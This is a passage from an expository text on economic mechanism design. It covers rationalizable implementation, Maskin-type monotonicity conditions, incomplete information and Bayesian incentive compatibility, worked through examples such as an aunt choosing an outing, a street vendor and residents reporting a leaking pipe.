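Merging states makes the whistle-blower's task harder. Suppose that some other rule also prescribes the same outcome in states 2 and 3, that the planner has merged them, and that the true state is 1. Carla would gain by objecting to a report of 2 but not 3, David would gain by objecting to 3 but not 2, and Emma would gain from neither objection. Agreement on either false report is not an equilibrium, because Carla would object to 2 and David to 3. But Carla will go along with the lie if she expects the others to report 3, David will if he expects them to report 2, and Emma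 will in either case, so all the false reports are rationalizable. To prevent this, a single agent must be able to block every state in the merged set.

There are two ways to make this precise. Write P(θ) for the set that contains θ. Bergemann and colleagues' condition, *strict Maskin monotonicity\**, requires a division into sets such that, whenever θ′ is outside P(θ), some agent i has one lottery y with

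u_i(f(θ), θ̂) > u_i(y, θ̂) for every θ̂ in P(θ), and u_i(y, θ′) > u_i(f(θ), θ′).

Xiong's *strict Maskin monotonicity\*\** is weaker, because it lets the agent use a different lottery against each reported state θ̂. Suppose that an agent gets 0 from the rule's outcome in every state and that the only alternatives are x and w:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1 | 2 |
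| w | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In state 1, the agent can ask for x if the others report 2 and for w if they report 3. No single lottery works against both reports. A lottery that gives x with probability p and w with probability q has utility 2q − p in state 2 and 2p − q in state 3. These add up to p + q, so they cannot both be negative. Xiong's mechanism therefore lets a dissenter submit a plan with one request for each state. If the other agents report different states in the same set, the report of the agent next in line determines which request applies.

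Bergemann and colleagues show that their condition is sufficient when the rule has no worst alternative, but they prove it necessary only for mechanisms with the "best-response property", which cannot be checked from the agents' preferences alone. Xiong proves that for three or more agents and a rule with no worst alternative, strict Maskin monotonicity\*\* is both necessary and sufficient. He gives an example of a rule that satisfies this condition but not the stronger one of Bergemann and colleagues, so requiring the best-response property did exclude some rules.

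### Why a cleverer mechanism cannot keep the states apart

The aunt might still hope for a different mechanism in which the children's messages show whether the film is good. But any mechanism that implements her rule must have exactly the same rationalizable messages in states 2 and 3. The proof has two steps:

1. Take a message that is rationalizable in state 3. It is a best reply to some belief under which the outcome is the museum. In state 2, the museum is every child's favourite, so no message can do better against the same belief. Every message that is rationalizable in state 3 is therefore rationalizable in state 2 as well.
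2. Take a message m that is rationalizable in state 2, and a belief that justifies some message in state 3. This belief includes only messages that are rationalizable in state 3 and hence, by step 1, in state 2. Together with m they must give the museum, because the mechanism implements the rule in state 2. In state 3, then, m does exactly as well against this belief as the best reply does, so it is a best reply too.

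The argument rests on comparing agents' lower contour sets, the lotteries each agent likes no more than the prescribed outcome. If a child likes the museum at least as much as some lottery in state 3, the child also does so in state 2. Whenever a rule prescribes the same outcome in two states and every agent's lower contour set in one state contains that agent's set in the other, a mechanism that implements the rule cannot separate the two states.

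A child in state 3 could object to a report of 2 by asking for the cinema, but nobody in state 2 could object to a report of 3. One missing objection is enough to force the merger. The merger also depends on the aunt's goal. If she wanted the children to go wherever they liked best, her rule would be responsive and satisfy strict Maskin monotonicity, so a mechanism could distinguish all three states.

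### Agents who already get their worst outcome

Xiong also studies what happens without the "no worst alternative" condition. An agent is *active* in a state if they like some outcome less than the one the rule prescribes there, and *inactive* otherwise. If a mechanism implements the rule, an inactive agent's message cannot affect the outcome. The agent has a rationalizable message that is a best reply to some belief under which the prescribed outcome results. Since that outcome is the agent's worst, every other message does at least as well against the same belief and is also a best reply. All of the agent's messages are therefore rationalizable, so they must all lead to the prescribed outcome.

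In one of Xiong's examples, a rule always gives agents 1, 2 and 3 their favourite outcome and agent 4 its worst. The rule fails the condition, but the planner can ignore agent 4 and use the mechanism for three agents. In another example, the inactive agent is 4 in state 1, 3 in state 2 and 2 in state 3. The planner does not know the state, so it cannot tell in advance whom to ignore. Xiong solves this by redefining agreement. If all the agents who are active in state θ report θ, the outcome is f(θ), whatever the others report.

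Under this definition, the order in which we delete false reports can matter. Suppose that the true state is 3. Only Alice gains by objecting to an agreement on 1, and only Bob gains by objecting to an agreement on 2. Alice is active in every state, but Bob is inactive in state 1. We cannot delete reports of 2 first, because Bob can report 2 and expect everyone else to report 1, in which case the mechanism ignores him and any message is a best reply.

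Deletion succeeds if we start with reports of 1. Alice would object to an agreement on 1, so she does not report 1. An agreement on 1 requires her report, so nobody can expect one now. Bob can then report 2 only if he expects an agreement on 2, but in that case he would rather object.

*Strict event monotonicity* expresses this requirement for a responsive rule. For any true state, it must be possible to list all the states, with the true one last, so that each false report on the list has a whistle-blower who is active in that state and in every later one. Xiong's main definition, which is equivalent, compares the true state θ′ with every non-empty set E of states. Unless f prescribes f(θ′) throughout E, some agent who is active in every state of E must have a strict preference reversal between some state in E and θ′. If the rule has no worst alternative, every agent is always active, so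 the order of the list does not matter and the condition reduces to strict Maskin monotonicity. Xiong argues that this is why the conditions for equilibrium and for rationalizability had looked so similar.

Another condition concerns states in which only one agent is active. Xiong calls this agent a dictator, because their report of such a state θ is enough to produce f(θ). Only the dictator can be the whistle-blower against a false report of θ, so they must have something better to ask for, whatever state the others report. In particular, in the true state the dictator must prefer the right outcome to f(θ). Xiong proves that with three or more agents, a mechanism can implement a responsive rule in rationalizable messages exactly when the rule satisfies this *dictator monotonicity* and strict event monotonicity. A combined condition, which also allows merged states, covers every rule, including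 those that are not responsive.

### Two agents

With only two agents, the planner cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is false, whereas with three a lone dissenter is easy to identify. The same outcome must therefore deter both agents from lying. If agent 1 reports state 2 and agent 2 reports state 1, the outcome must not reward agent 1 for lying in state 1 or agent 2 for lying in state 2.

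*Two-Player Rationalizable Implementation* (Jain, Korpela and Lombardi, 2023) gives an example in which this is possible in equilibrium but not under rationalizability. The rule prescribes b in state 1, b′ in state 2 and a in state 3. Both agents get 0 from b and from b′ in every state. For every outcome, agent 1's utility in state 1 is the negative of agent 2's utility in state 2.

Suppose again that agent 1 reports 2 and agent 2 reports 1. The outcome must give agent 1 at most 0 in state 1 and agent 2 at most 0 in state 2. Since one utility is the negative of the other, both must be 0. A planner who relies on equilibrium can choose an outcome g that is worth 0 to agent 1 in state 1 and to agent 2 in state 2, but −3 to both agents in state 3. The agents then have a reason to abandon these conflicting reports in state 3. Further messages can keep the reports from being an equilibrium in the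 other two states.

Under rationalizability, the mechanism cannot use g. In state 1, agent 1 expects 0 from falsely reporting state 2, the same as from an honest report. The false report is therefore rationalizable, and the outcome it leads to must be b. But then neither agent can gain by changing their message when the reports conflict in state 3, because anything worth at most 0 to agent 1 in state 1 is also worth at most 0 to agent 1 in state 3, and the same holds for agent 2 with states 2 and 3. So b is rationalizable in state 3, where the rule prescribes a. The rule is responsive, has no worst alternative and satisfies Maskin monotonicity, which would be enough for implementation with three agents.

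The difficulty disappears if some outcome is always worse for both agents than what the rule prescribes, as the blackout was for Alice and Bob, or if the mechanism can impose fines. For other cases, Jain and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition, which requires the whistle-blower to also block the false reports that each agent can send without risking a worse outcome.

All the conditions that involve merged states require that some suitable division of the states exists, and there are many to check, with 52 possible divisions of five states and 115,975 of ten. Jain and colleagues also show how to build the right one. They start with every state in a set of its own. If no agent can block all the reports from one set when the true state is in another, they merge the two sets. Reports from a larger set are harder to block, so one merger may force others, and they repeat the process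 until nothing changes. With two agents, they alternate these mergers with steps that update the list of reports the planner cannot punish. If the process puts two states with different outcomes into the same set, no mechanism can implement the rule.

In the aunt's case, which has three agents, the same reasoning merges states 2 and 3, because no child in state 2 can object to a report of state 3. Some child can still object to a report of rain when it is sunny, and to a report of sun when it rains, so the process stops with the sets {1} and {2, 3}.

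### Integer games and finite mechanisms

The canonical mechanism eliminates bad outcomes by leaving some agents without a best reply, and real people probably would not behave as the theory requires. In state 3, the children all prefer the cinema to the museum. If they disagree widely and each names 1,000 and the cinema, they go there with probability 0.999. If the fallback is worth 1, each child's expected utility is 1.999, compared with 1 from the museum. This is ruled out in theory only because naming 1,001 would be better still, by about a millionth of a unit. If the form allowed no number above 1,000, naming 1,000 would be a best reply and the cinema would be a rationalizable outcome.

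Xiong uses a separate request for each state, which adds a complication. In state 3, David may report 2, since reports of 2 and 3 both count as agreement. If David is next in line and Carla expects this report, she can ask for the cinema, and again no integer is large enough. The theorem still holds, because a message is rationalizable if some belief justifies it, and Carla's messages have other justifications. But the theory doesn't predict what Carla does if she holds this belief.

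One reply is that the canonical mechanism is a tool for proofs. It has to work for every rule that satisfies the conditions, so it cannot exploit anything special about a particular case. The aunt does not need it, because she can let Carla choose between the park and the museum, and Carla will choose the park when it is sunny and the museum when it rains. This mechanism has two messages and takes one round of deletion.

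Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Rationalizable implementation in finite mechanisms*, show that a finite mechanism can also work for harder problems than the aunt's if the planner can use lotteries and money. Their mechanism uses neither integer games nor modulo games, a finite variant in which the sum of the agents' numbers determines the winner. Nobody pays or receives money in any rationalizable outcome, so the transfers serve only as threats and promises. The mechanism still works if the planner's assumptions about the agents' information are slightly wrong. It can implement only the rules that satisfy Bergemann and colleagues' starred condition, with a single lottery against all the states in a set, and it can implement all of them.

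A finite mechanism needs the single lottery because every belief has a best reply in such a mechanism. Suppose that states 2 and 3 have the same rationalizable messages, and that an agent in state 1 would gain by objecting when the others send some mixture of these messages. In states 2 and 3, the agent's best replies to this mixture are rationalizable and so give the rule's outcome. The objection must then be worse than that outcome in both states, or it would be rationalizable there too. A rule that satisfies only Xiong's weaker condition therefore requires infinitely many messages.

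Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1992 that a finite mechanism with small fines can implement almost any rule approximately, giving the right outcome with probability close to one. They split the decision into many small parts, so that a small fine for whoever lies first outweighs the gain from lying about any one part. Deletion removes lies about the first part, then the second, and so on. The drawback is that very small fines require very many parts, and the prediction then relies on as many layers of knowledge about rationality.

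Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, shorten the chain to two rounds by assuming that agents slightly prefer to tell the truth. If the planner can also, roughly speaking, punish one agent without affecting the others, a simple mechanism can implement any rule, even with only two agents. The assumption also removes the aunt's difficulty with the film, because a child who slightly prefers honesty has a reason to report a dull film in state 2 and a good one in state 3, even though the outing is the same.

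## Rationalizable behaviour when an agent cannot tell states apart

The three children in the aunt's example all knew the weather. A street vendor who has to load a cart the evening before does not. The vendor can load ice cream (X), umbrellas (Y) or newspapers (Z), and earns the following:

| | State 1: sun | State 2: rain |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

The mechanism has one agent, a vendor, and three messages, X, Y and Z. A vendor who knows the state never chooses Z, because X earns more in the sun and Y earns more in the rain. A vendor who cannot tell the states apart and gives state 1 probability p expects 3p from X, 3(1 − p) from Y and 2 from Z. X earns more than Z in expectation only if p is above 2/3, and Y does only if p is below 1/3. When p is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, Z is the only rationalizable message.

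The rationalizable set on a cell is therefore not the union of the sets at its states. The union here is {X, Y}, but the rationalizable set for a vendor with p = 1/2 is {Z}. A planner who sees newspapers on the cart can conclude that the vendor did not know the weather.

If the planner knows only that the vendor's cell is {1, 2}, p could be anything from 0 to 1 and all three messages are rationalizable. To predict more precisely, the planner needs to know the vendor's type, which includes the probabilities.

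### Beliefs that fit a type's information

With several agents, each must also form beliefs about what the others will send, which may depend on what the others know. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, extended rationalizability to this case. Start with a collection S that gives every type t_i of every agent i a set of messages S_i(t_i). An operator b turns S into a new collection. It keeps a message for type t_i if there is a belief λ, about the others' types, the state and the others' messages, that meets three conditions:

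1. *The others stay within their sets.* If λ gives positive probability to type t_j sending message m_j, then m_j is in S_j(t_j).
2. *The belief fits the type's information.* For every combination of the others' types and the state, adding up λ over the others' messages gives exactly the probability that t_i already assigned to that combination.
3. *The message is a best reply to λ.*

Each type has its own set of messages, so messages are deleted type by type. Once b has removed a message for one type of Alice, Bob can no longer expect that type to send it, but he can still expect it from another type. A type's beliefs must also fit its information, so a vendor who gives sun probability 1/2 cannot justify choosing ice cream by being sure of sun. But the conditions do not limit how the others' messages may vary with the state, and this is the correlation in the concept's name.

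Larger message sets permit more beliefs, so b(S) never shrinks when the sets in S grow. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, b therefore has a largest fixed point, which is the largest collection S with b(S) = S. The messages in this collection are the *interim correlated rationalizable* messages. The definition uses the largest fixed point because the empty collection is usually a fixed point too.

Maskin's two-by-two energy table can fail when Alice knows the state and Bob does not. Applying the operator for each probability q that Bob might assign to state 1 shows what happens. Each consumer has utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the best source to the worst. The three types are Alice in state 1, Alice in state 2, and Bob.

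1. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, so b removes Top for that type.
2. Bob now expects Bottom in state 2, where Right gives him gas and Left gives him nuclear, so Right is better by 2. In state 1, Left is better by 1 if Alice picks Top and by 3 if she picks Bottom. If q is above 2/3, Left is his only best reply, and if q is below 2/5, Right is.
3. In state 1, Alice picks Top if she is sure of Left and Bottom if she is sure of Right.

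If q is above 2/3, the authority gets oil in state 1, as it wanted, but nuclear in state 2. If q is below 2/5, it gets gas in both states. For values in between, Bob may choose either column and Alice may choose either row in state 1, so every source is possible in that state. The table worked when both consumers knew the state, but now it fails for every q.

Different types of an agent may hold different beliefs about the other agents, even when they have the same information about them. *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a game in which Ann knows the state and Bob does not. The state affects only Bob's utility. Ann earns 6 from playing up if Bob goes left and 0 if he goes right. Playing down earns her 0 if he goes left and 6 if he goes right, and a safe choice always earns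 her 4. Bob earns 4 from going right. Going left earns him 6 if Ann plays up in state 1 or down in state 2, and 0 otherwise. So he goes left only if he thinks Ann probably expects him to go left when the state is 1 and right when it is 2. Interim rationalizability permits this because Ann's belief about Bob can differ between states. If she had to form one belief about Bob before learning the state, she would not play up in one state and down in the other, and Bob would always go right.

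### A message that survives infinitely many rounds

When every agent has finitely many messages, repeated deletion leads to the largest fixed point. Dekel and colleagues show that this holds even if there are infinitely many types, as long as the set of states is finite. In an infinite mechanism, deletion may have to continue after infinitely many rounds, a possibility Barton Lipman examined in 1994.

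Suppose two agents can each pass, for a payoff of 0, or name a whole number. Naming 0 always loses 1. Naming a larger number n wins 1 if the other agent names n − 1, and loses 1 otherwise. Agent 1 can also bet that agent 2 will name a number, which wins 1 if agent 2 does and loses 1 otherwise.

The first round deletes 0, because passing is always better. The second deletes 1, because nobody can now expect 0, and so on for every number in turn. The bet survives each of these rounds, since agent 2 can still name higher numbers. After all of them, no numbers are left, so agent 2 can only pass and the bet loses. Deleting the bet takes one more round after infinitely many others, which makes the process *transfinite*.

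The largest fixed point gives the right answer without any counting. A collection that contained the bet would also have to include a number for agent 2 to name, and including any number would require including the one below it, down to 0, which no belief can justify. This is why Kunimoto and colleagues, like Xiong, define the rationalizable messages by the fixed point.

### States that no agent can tell apart

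Bob has only one type in the energy example, so he has the same rationalizable messages in both states. In general, an agent's rationalizable messages are the same throughout an information cell, because they depend on the agent's type, which does not change within the cell.

This puts a basic limit on what a planner can achieve. Suppose that no agent can tell state θ from state θ′. Then:

1. Every agent has the same type in both states, and so the same rationalizable messages.
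2. The rationalizable message profiles are therefore the same in both states.
3. If the mechanism implements the rule, at least one such profile exists. It leads to a single outcome or lottery, which must be f(θ) and also f(θ′).

So f(θ) = f(θ′). If neither Alice nor Bob could tell the present-minded state from the future-minded one, no mechanism would give the authority oil in the first state and gas in the second. An implementable rule must prescribe the same outcome throughout each cell of the join of the agents' partitions. The same limit applies to equilibrium implementation, because agents can still act only on what they know. The planner can distinguish states within a cell only with information from another source, such as the water meter.

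When at least one agent can tell two states apart, the limit allows the outcomes in those states to differ, but there may be no mechanism that produces those outcomes. In the example above, Alice knows the state, but Maskin's table still fails.

### Messages that vary with an unknown state

This example shows how much the freedom to correlate matters. Someone tosses a coin and covers it. Agent 2 has to call heads or tails and gains nothing from being right. Agent 1 can take 0.6 for certain or accept a bet that pays 1 if agent 2's call is correct. Neither agent has seen the coin, both think heads and tails equally likely, and all this is common knowledge.

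Both calls are rationalizable for agent 2, who has nothing at stake, so agent 1 may believe that agent 2's call will match the coin. This belief still gives each side of the coin probability 1/2, so it fits agent 1's information. It also makes the bet worth 1, so the bet is interim correlated rationalizable.

*Interim independent rationalizability* excludes such beliefs. It requires agent 1 to believe that, given agent 2's type, the call is independent of the coin. With more agents, their messages must also be independent of one another. The bet is then worth 0.5 whatever agent 1 expects agent 2 to say, so only the certain 0.6 is rationalizable.

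Now suppose that each agent also receives a red or a black card. The colours match with probability 2/3 if the coin shows heads and 1/3 if it shows tails. An agent's own card gives no information about the coin, so both agents still think heads and tails equally likely, and this is still common knowledge. But agent 1, holding a red card, may expect agent 2 to call heads with a red card and tails with a black one. Agent 2's call would then be correct with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth more than 0.6 and is now rationalizable even under the independent version.

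The story follows an example by Dekel and colleagues. Ely and Pęski (2006) found a similar one in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*. The cards change the independent version's predictions without changing anyone's beliefs about the coin or about the other's beliefs about the coin. The correlated version's predictions are the same with or without the cards. More generally, Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same beliefs about the state, about the others' beliefs about the state, and so on, have the same interim correlated rationalizable messages.

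Ely and Pęski keep the independent version and describe types in more detail instead. For each type, they record what the agent would believe about the state after learning the other agent's type. Agent 1's belief would stay at 1/2 without cards but move to 2/3 or 1/3 with them. Ely and Pęski prove that these conditional beliefs, together with beliefs about them at every higher level, determine the independent rationalizable messages in every two-agent game. A planner who uses this approach must know about the cards.

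The correlated version can also allow beliefs that seem strange. In another example by Dekel and colleagues, two agents think two states equally likely and can bet on which is true. Betting costs 1. If both bet, the loser also pays the winner 3, so the winner gains 2 and the loser loses 4. Each may expect the other to bet only in the state where the other loses. Betting then gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability, an average gain of 0.5, while abstaining gives 0. Both agents may therefore bet and lose 2 between them, although neither knows anything that the other does not. Under independence, betting loses 1 on average whatever the other does, so nobody bets.

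Dekel and colleagues reply that such a belief describes one agent's uncertainty and does not imply that the coin or the state influences anybody's choice. An agent who does not know what determines the other's choice has no reason to be sure that the choice is unrelated to what determines the state. Robert Aumann made the same argument in 1987 about beliefs that treat the choices of two other players as correlated. Dekel and colleagues also show that interim correlated rationalizability is exactly what follows from common certainty of the agents' rationality and their types' beliefs, meaning that everyone is certain of them, certain that everyone is certain, and so on. The independent version also requires common certainty of independent beliefs.

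One compromise would let an agent believe that the others' messages are correlated with one another but not with the state. Dekel and colleagues object that the prediction would then depend on people whose choices affect nobody's payoffs. If such a person joins the betting game and knows the state, agent 1 may believe that agent 2's choice is correlated with that person's. Since that person's choice depends on the state, betting becomes rationalizable again.

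*Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) points out that the dispute matters less when the agents would know the state after pooling their information. Their types together then determine the state, so once the types are fixed, the others' messages cannot also vary with the state. With two agents, the correlated and independent versions then agree. The pooling condition holds for the residents with the leaking pipe and in the model of Kunimoto and colleagues, where the state is the combination of types.

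### When the planner does not know the probabilities

The vendor had three rationalizable messages when the planner knew only the cell. Bergemann and Morris define *belief-free rationalizability* for this situation. Under this definition, an agent may hold any belief that assigns zero probability to every combination of state and types that the agent's own type rules out.

The difference can be large when one agent's choice depends on another's. Suppose that residents A and B could repair pipe 3, but not the other pipes. The repair is worth 60 to each of them and requires each to have bought a tool for 30. Pipe 3 leaks, and B knows this from checking it. A has found pipe 1 dry and, with the probabilities given earlier, thinks that pipe 3 leaks with probability 1/3. A tool is worth at most 20 to A, which is less than its price, so A does not buy one. B can work this out and does not buy one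 either, despite knowing that pipe 3 leaks.

If the planner knows only the cells, A may be almost certain that pipe 3 leaks and may expect B to buy a tool, and B may expect A to buy one. Buying is then belief-free rationalizable for both. Bergemann and Morris prove a general version of this result for two agents. In this example, interim correlated rationalizability permits buying only if A gives probability at least 30/60 to the event that pipe 3 leaks and B buys, with similar requirements on each further layer of beliefs. Belief-free rationalizability requires only that each layer be possible.

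A planner may also know something in between, such as that the agents consider every state at least slightly likely. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) covers such cases with *Δ-rationalizability*. The planner lists what each agent might privately know and, for each case, a set Δ of permitted beliefs about what the others know and do, rather than starting from types with fixed beliefs. Deletion then removes a combination of private information and message if no permitted belief about the others' surviving combinations makes the message a best reply. Battigalli and colleagues show how this approach relates to interim correlated rationalizability, which results if Δ completely fixes the agents' beliefs about the state and about one another's beliefs.

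Restrictions may also concern behaviour. For example, bidders in an auction might all believe that any bid above the lowest possible valuation has some chance of winning. Such restrictions can conflict with what rational agents would do, and then no message is rationalizable. If the game is finite and the restrictions concern only what the others know, every agent has a rationalizable message.

Battigalli (2003), in *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, uses two competing firms as an example. Suppose that the price is 100 minus total output. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 10, which both firms know. Firm 2's unit cost is between 4 and 16, and only firm 2 knows it. If both firms knew that firm 2's cost was 10, each firm's only rationalizable output would be 30. If firm 1 may have any belief about firm 2's cost, firm 1's rationalizable outputs run from 28 to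 32, and those of firm 2 with a cost of 10 therefore run from 29 to 31. Even though firm 2 knows the state, it has more rationalizable outputs than it would if firm 1 knew the state too. Restricting Δ can remove the extra outputs. If it is common knowledge that firm 1 expects a cost of 10 on average, firm 1 produces 30, and so does firm 2 if its cost is 10.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi also apply their method to a version of Solomon's problem in which the planner can charge money. The planner wants to give an object to whichever of two agents values it more. Agent 1 values it at 2 or 3 and agent 2 at 1 or 2. Each knows only their own value, but it is common knowledge between them that agent 1's is higher. The planner does not know which agent has the higher value. Each agent first decides whether to enter. If only one enters, that agent gets the object free. If both enter, each pays a fee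 of less than 1/4 and bids 1, 2 or 3. The higher bidder gets the object and pays the bid. In a tie, each gets the object with probability 1/4 and pays the bid only if they get it.

1. Nobody who values the object at 2 or less bids 3.
2. Agent 1 with value 3 therefore enters and bids 2, which earns at least 1/4 before the fee.
3. Agent 2 with value 2 knows that agent 1's value is 3, expects a bid of 2 and stays out. Agent 2 with value 1 no longer has a reason to bid more than 1.
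4. Agent 1 with value 2 knows that agent 2's value is 1, so agent 1 enters and bids 1.
5. Agent 2 with value 1 can now only lose the fee by entering, and stays out.

Agent 1 gets the object, and nobody pays anything. The argument depends on what the agents know about each other. If agent 2 with value 2 could believe that agent 1's value was also 2, agent 2 might enter, hoping that agent 1 would stay out.

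## Incentives to reveal partial knowledge, and the problem of coordinated lies

When only one agent can tell two states apart, the planner can give those states different outcomes only by relying on that agent. Alice was in this position when she knew whether the consumers cared about the present or the future and Bob did not. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, but Alice prefers gas to oil in both. So Maskin's table failed for every belief Bob might hold, and no other mechanism can do better.

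### What a lone informant must gain from honesty

Suppose that some mechanism implemented the authority's rule. Bob has only one type, so he has the same rationalizable messages in both states. Any message that is rationalizable for Alice in state 2 produces gas when combined with any of Bob's rationalizable messages. She can send the same message in state 1, where gas is worth 3 to her and oil 2. A message that leads to oil is therefore never her best reply in state 1, so the mechanism cannot produce oil there, even though the rule requires it.

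The authority can solve the problem by paying Alice an amount p whenever it chooses oil. Suppose that a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to her. In state 1 she gets 2 + p from oil and 3 from gas, and in state 2 she gets p from oil and 2 from gas. The payment has to make her prefer oil in state 1 but still prefer gas in state 2, so p must lie between 1 and 2.

Bayesian incentive compatibility generalises these comparisons. Write U_i(f | t_i) for the expected utility of type t_i when everyone reports honestly, and U_i(f; t′_i | t_i) for its expected utility when it alone lies and reports t′_i. The condition is

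U_i(f | t_i) ≥ U_i(f; t′_i | t_i) for every agent i and all types t_i and t′_i.

The expectation uses the type's interim beliefs about the others, so a lie may benefit the type in some states as long as it does not do so on average.

This condition is necessary for any mechanism to produce f in a *Bayesian equilibrium*, where each type's message is a best reply to the messages that the other agents' types send. Any type can send the message of another type, so in equilibrium it must not gain by doing so. The same reasoning gives the *revelation principle*: if some mechanism has an equilibrium that produces f, then honesty is an equilibrium of the *direct mechanism*, in which agents report their types and the planner applies f.

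Rationalizability also excludes the two end points, for the same reason that it requires strict Maskin monotonicity. If p is exactly 1 or exactly 2, Alice is indifferent in one of the states, and the authority may get the wrong source. With p = 1.5, the authority can let Alice choose between gas and oil with the payment, and one round of deletion gives the right result.

In general, the inequality must be strict whenever the rule responds to the lie, meaning that replacing t_i with t′_i changes the outcome for some combination of the others' types. Kunimoto and colleagues call this *strict-if-responsive* Bayesian incentive compatibility. They show that a planner can implement a rule in rationalizable messages only if it, or an equivalent rule, satisfies this condition.

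### Reports that the others can check

In the leaking-pipe example, suppose each resident gets 6 if the planner digs up the leaking pipe, 4 if the planner digs up another old pipe and 0 from a month without water. Pipe 1 runs under A's patio, so A loses 3 whenever the planner digs there. In state 1, where pipe 1 leaks, A therefore gets 3 if the planner digs up pipe 1 and 4 if the planner digs up another old pipe.

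If only A and B had inspected their pipes, only A could tell state 1 from state 2. By hiding the leak in pipe 1, A would make the planner conclude that pipe 2 leaks, and would gain 1, so the planner's rule would violate Bayesian incentive compatibility.

C's inspection of pipe 2 removes this temptation. If A hides the leak, all three residents report dry pipes, and the planner can see that somebody is wrong. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986), in *Implementation in differential information economies*, studied this kind of setting, called *non-exclusive information*, in which the others' pooled knowledge always reveals whatever any one agent knows. In terms of partitions, the join of the others' partitions is at least as fine as the agent's own. Complete information, where every agent knows the state, is the extreme case. Wettstein (1986), in *Implementation Theory in Economies with Incomplete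 Information*, gives a simple numerical form in which each agent observes one number and the numbers always add up to zero, so the others can work out any one agent's number.

Bochet (2003), in *Switching from Complete to Incomplete Information*, states the condition in terms of types. Changing one agent's type in a possible combination of types always gives an impossible combination. The planner can therefore punish any agent who lies alone, as with the residents, and Bochet notes that incentive compatibility is then "vacuously satisfied".

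Suppose that the residents report their cells and the planner cuts off the water if the reports are inconsistent. Three of the eight possible profiles are consistent:

| A reports | B reports | C reports | Outcome | A single lie produces this profile in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | dig up pipe 1 | no state |
| {2, 3} | {1, 2} | {2} | dig up pipe 2 | no state |
| {2, 3} | {3} | {1, 3} | dig up pipe 3 | no state |
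| {2, 3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | no water | state 1 (A lies), 2 (C lies) or 3 (B lies) |
| {1} | {3} | {1, 3} | no water | state 1 (B lies) or 3 (A lies) |
| {1} | {1, 2} | {2} | no water | state 1 (C lies) or 2 (A lies) |
| {2, 3} | {3} | {2} | no water | state 2 (B lies) or 3 (C lies) |
| {1} | {3} | {2} | no water | no state |

Honesty is now a strict equilibrium. A gets 3 by admitting to the leak under the patio and 0 by hiding it, and any other lie by one agent alone lowers the liar's payoff by 6.

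The planner can always detect when only one resident lies, but cannot tell which one. If all three report dry pipes, the liar is A in state 1, C in state 2 and B in state 3, so the planner cannot punish only the liar. Wettstein makes a related objection to mechanisms of this period, that a slight mistake in one agent's message can cause a huge change in the outcome. His own mechanism is almost continuous, so small errors have small effects.

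### A lie that everyone joins

Now suppose that the residents always report as if the state were 1, so A reports {1}, B reports {1, 2} and C reports {1, 3}. The planner digs up pipe 1 every time. In state 2, A and C are lying, and C has seen the leak in pipe 2. But if C alone tells the truth, the reports are inconsistent and C loses the water as well. A would rather keep the patio intact, but if A alone told the truth, that would also cut off the water. So this is an equilibrium, and each resident strictly prefers to go along with it, because the threat that deters a resident from lying alone also deters one from telling the truth alone.

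Always reporting as if the state were 2 is an equilibrium for the same reason, and so is always reporting as if it were 3. In an even worse equilibrium, all three residents always claim to have found the leak. If one of them backs down, two competing claims remain, so the water stays off whatever any one resident does.

All eight message profiles are rationalizable in every state, and so are all four outcomes. If A expects both of the others to report dry pipes, A's best reply is to report {1}. If A expects exactly one of them to report a leak, A's best reply is {2, 3}. These are A's best replies whatever A has found, because losing the water is A's worst outcome in every state. B and C are in the same position, so the first round of elimination removes no messages and the process stops.

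The example shows that even strict incentives for honesty do not give full implementation. Similarly, *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that a planner can restrict attention to direct mechanisms in every environment only by assuming that the agents will play the planner's favourite equilibrium. One construction in the proof has two agents with two types each. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies, so lying together is as stable as telling the truth together.

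Whitmeyer removes the bad equilibrium by giving each agent a third message. Suppose that sending it earns 1 against a lie and −0.5 against the truth or another third message. An agent who faces a third message gets 0 for honesty and −1 for lying. The third message is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so the first round deletes both lies. Once the lies are gone, honesty is better than the third message, so the second round leaves only honesty.

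An added message does not always help under rationalizability. Palfrey (1995), in *Implementation Theory*, discusses an example by Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson in which each of two agents has two equally likely, independent types:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, type 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1, type 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Agent 2, type 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2, type 2 | 2 | 1 | −8 |

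The rule prescribes b if agent 2 has type 2. Otherwise it prescribes a if agent 1 has type 1 and c if agent 1 has type 2. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but so is both agents always reporting type 2, which always gives b. To fix this, Palfrey lets agent 1 add the word "truth" or "lie", and the planner reverses agent 2's report if agent 1 says "lie". When both agents always report type 2, agent 1 gains by saying "lie", which changes b to c, and agent 2 then prefers to report type 1. This eliminates the bad equilibrium, and every remaining equilibrium gives the outcome the rule prescribes.

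But agent 2 with type 1 expects a payoff of (2 + 0)/2 = 1 from honesty, and lying leads to b, which also gives a payoff of 1. The rule responds to this lie, so the rule violates the strict condition. Palfrey's mechanism implements the rule in Bayesian equilibrium, but no mechanism can implement it in rationalizable messages.

### Lies that respect information cells

A *deception* is a plan by which agents of one type behave as if they were another. It consists of a function α_i for each agent i, and an agent of type t_i behaves like type α_i(t_i). Agents are honest when every α_i leaves every type unchanged.

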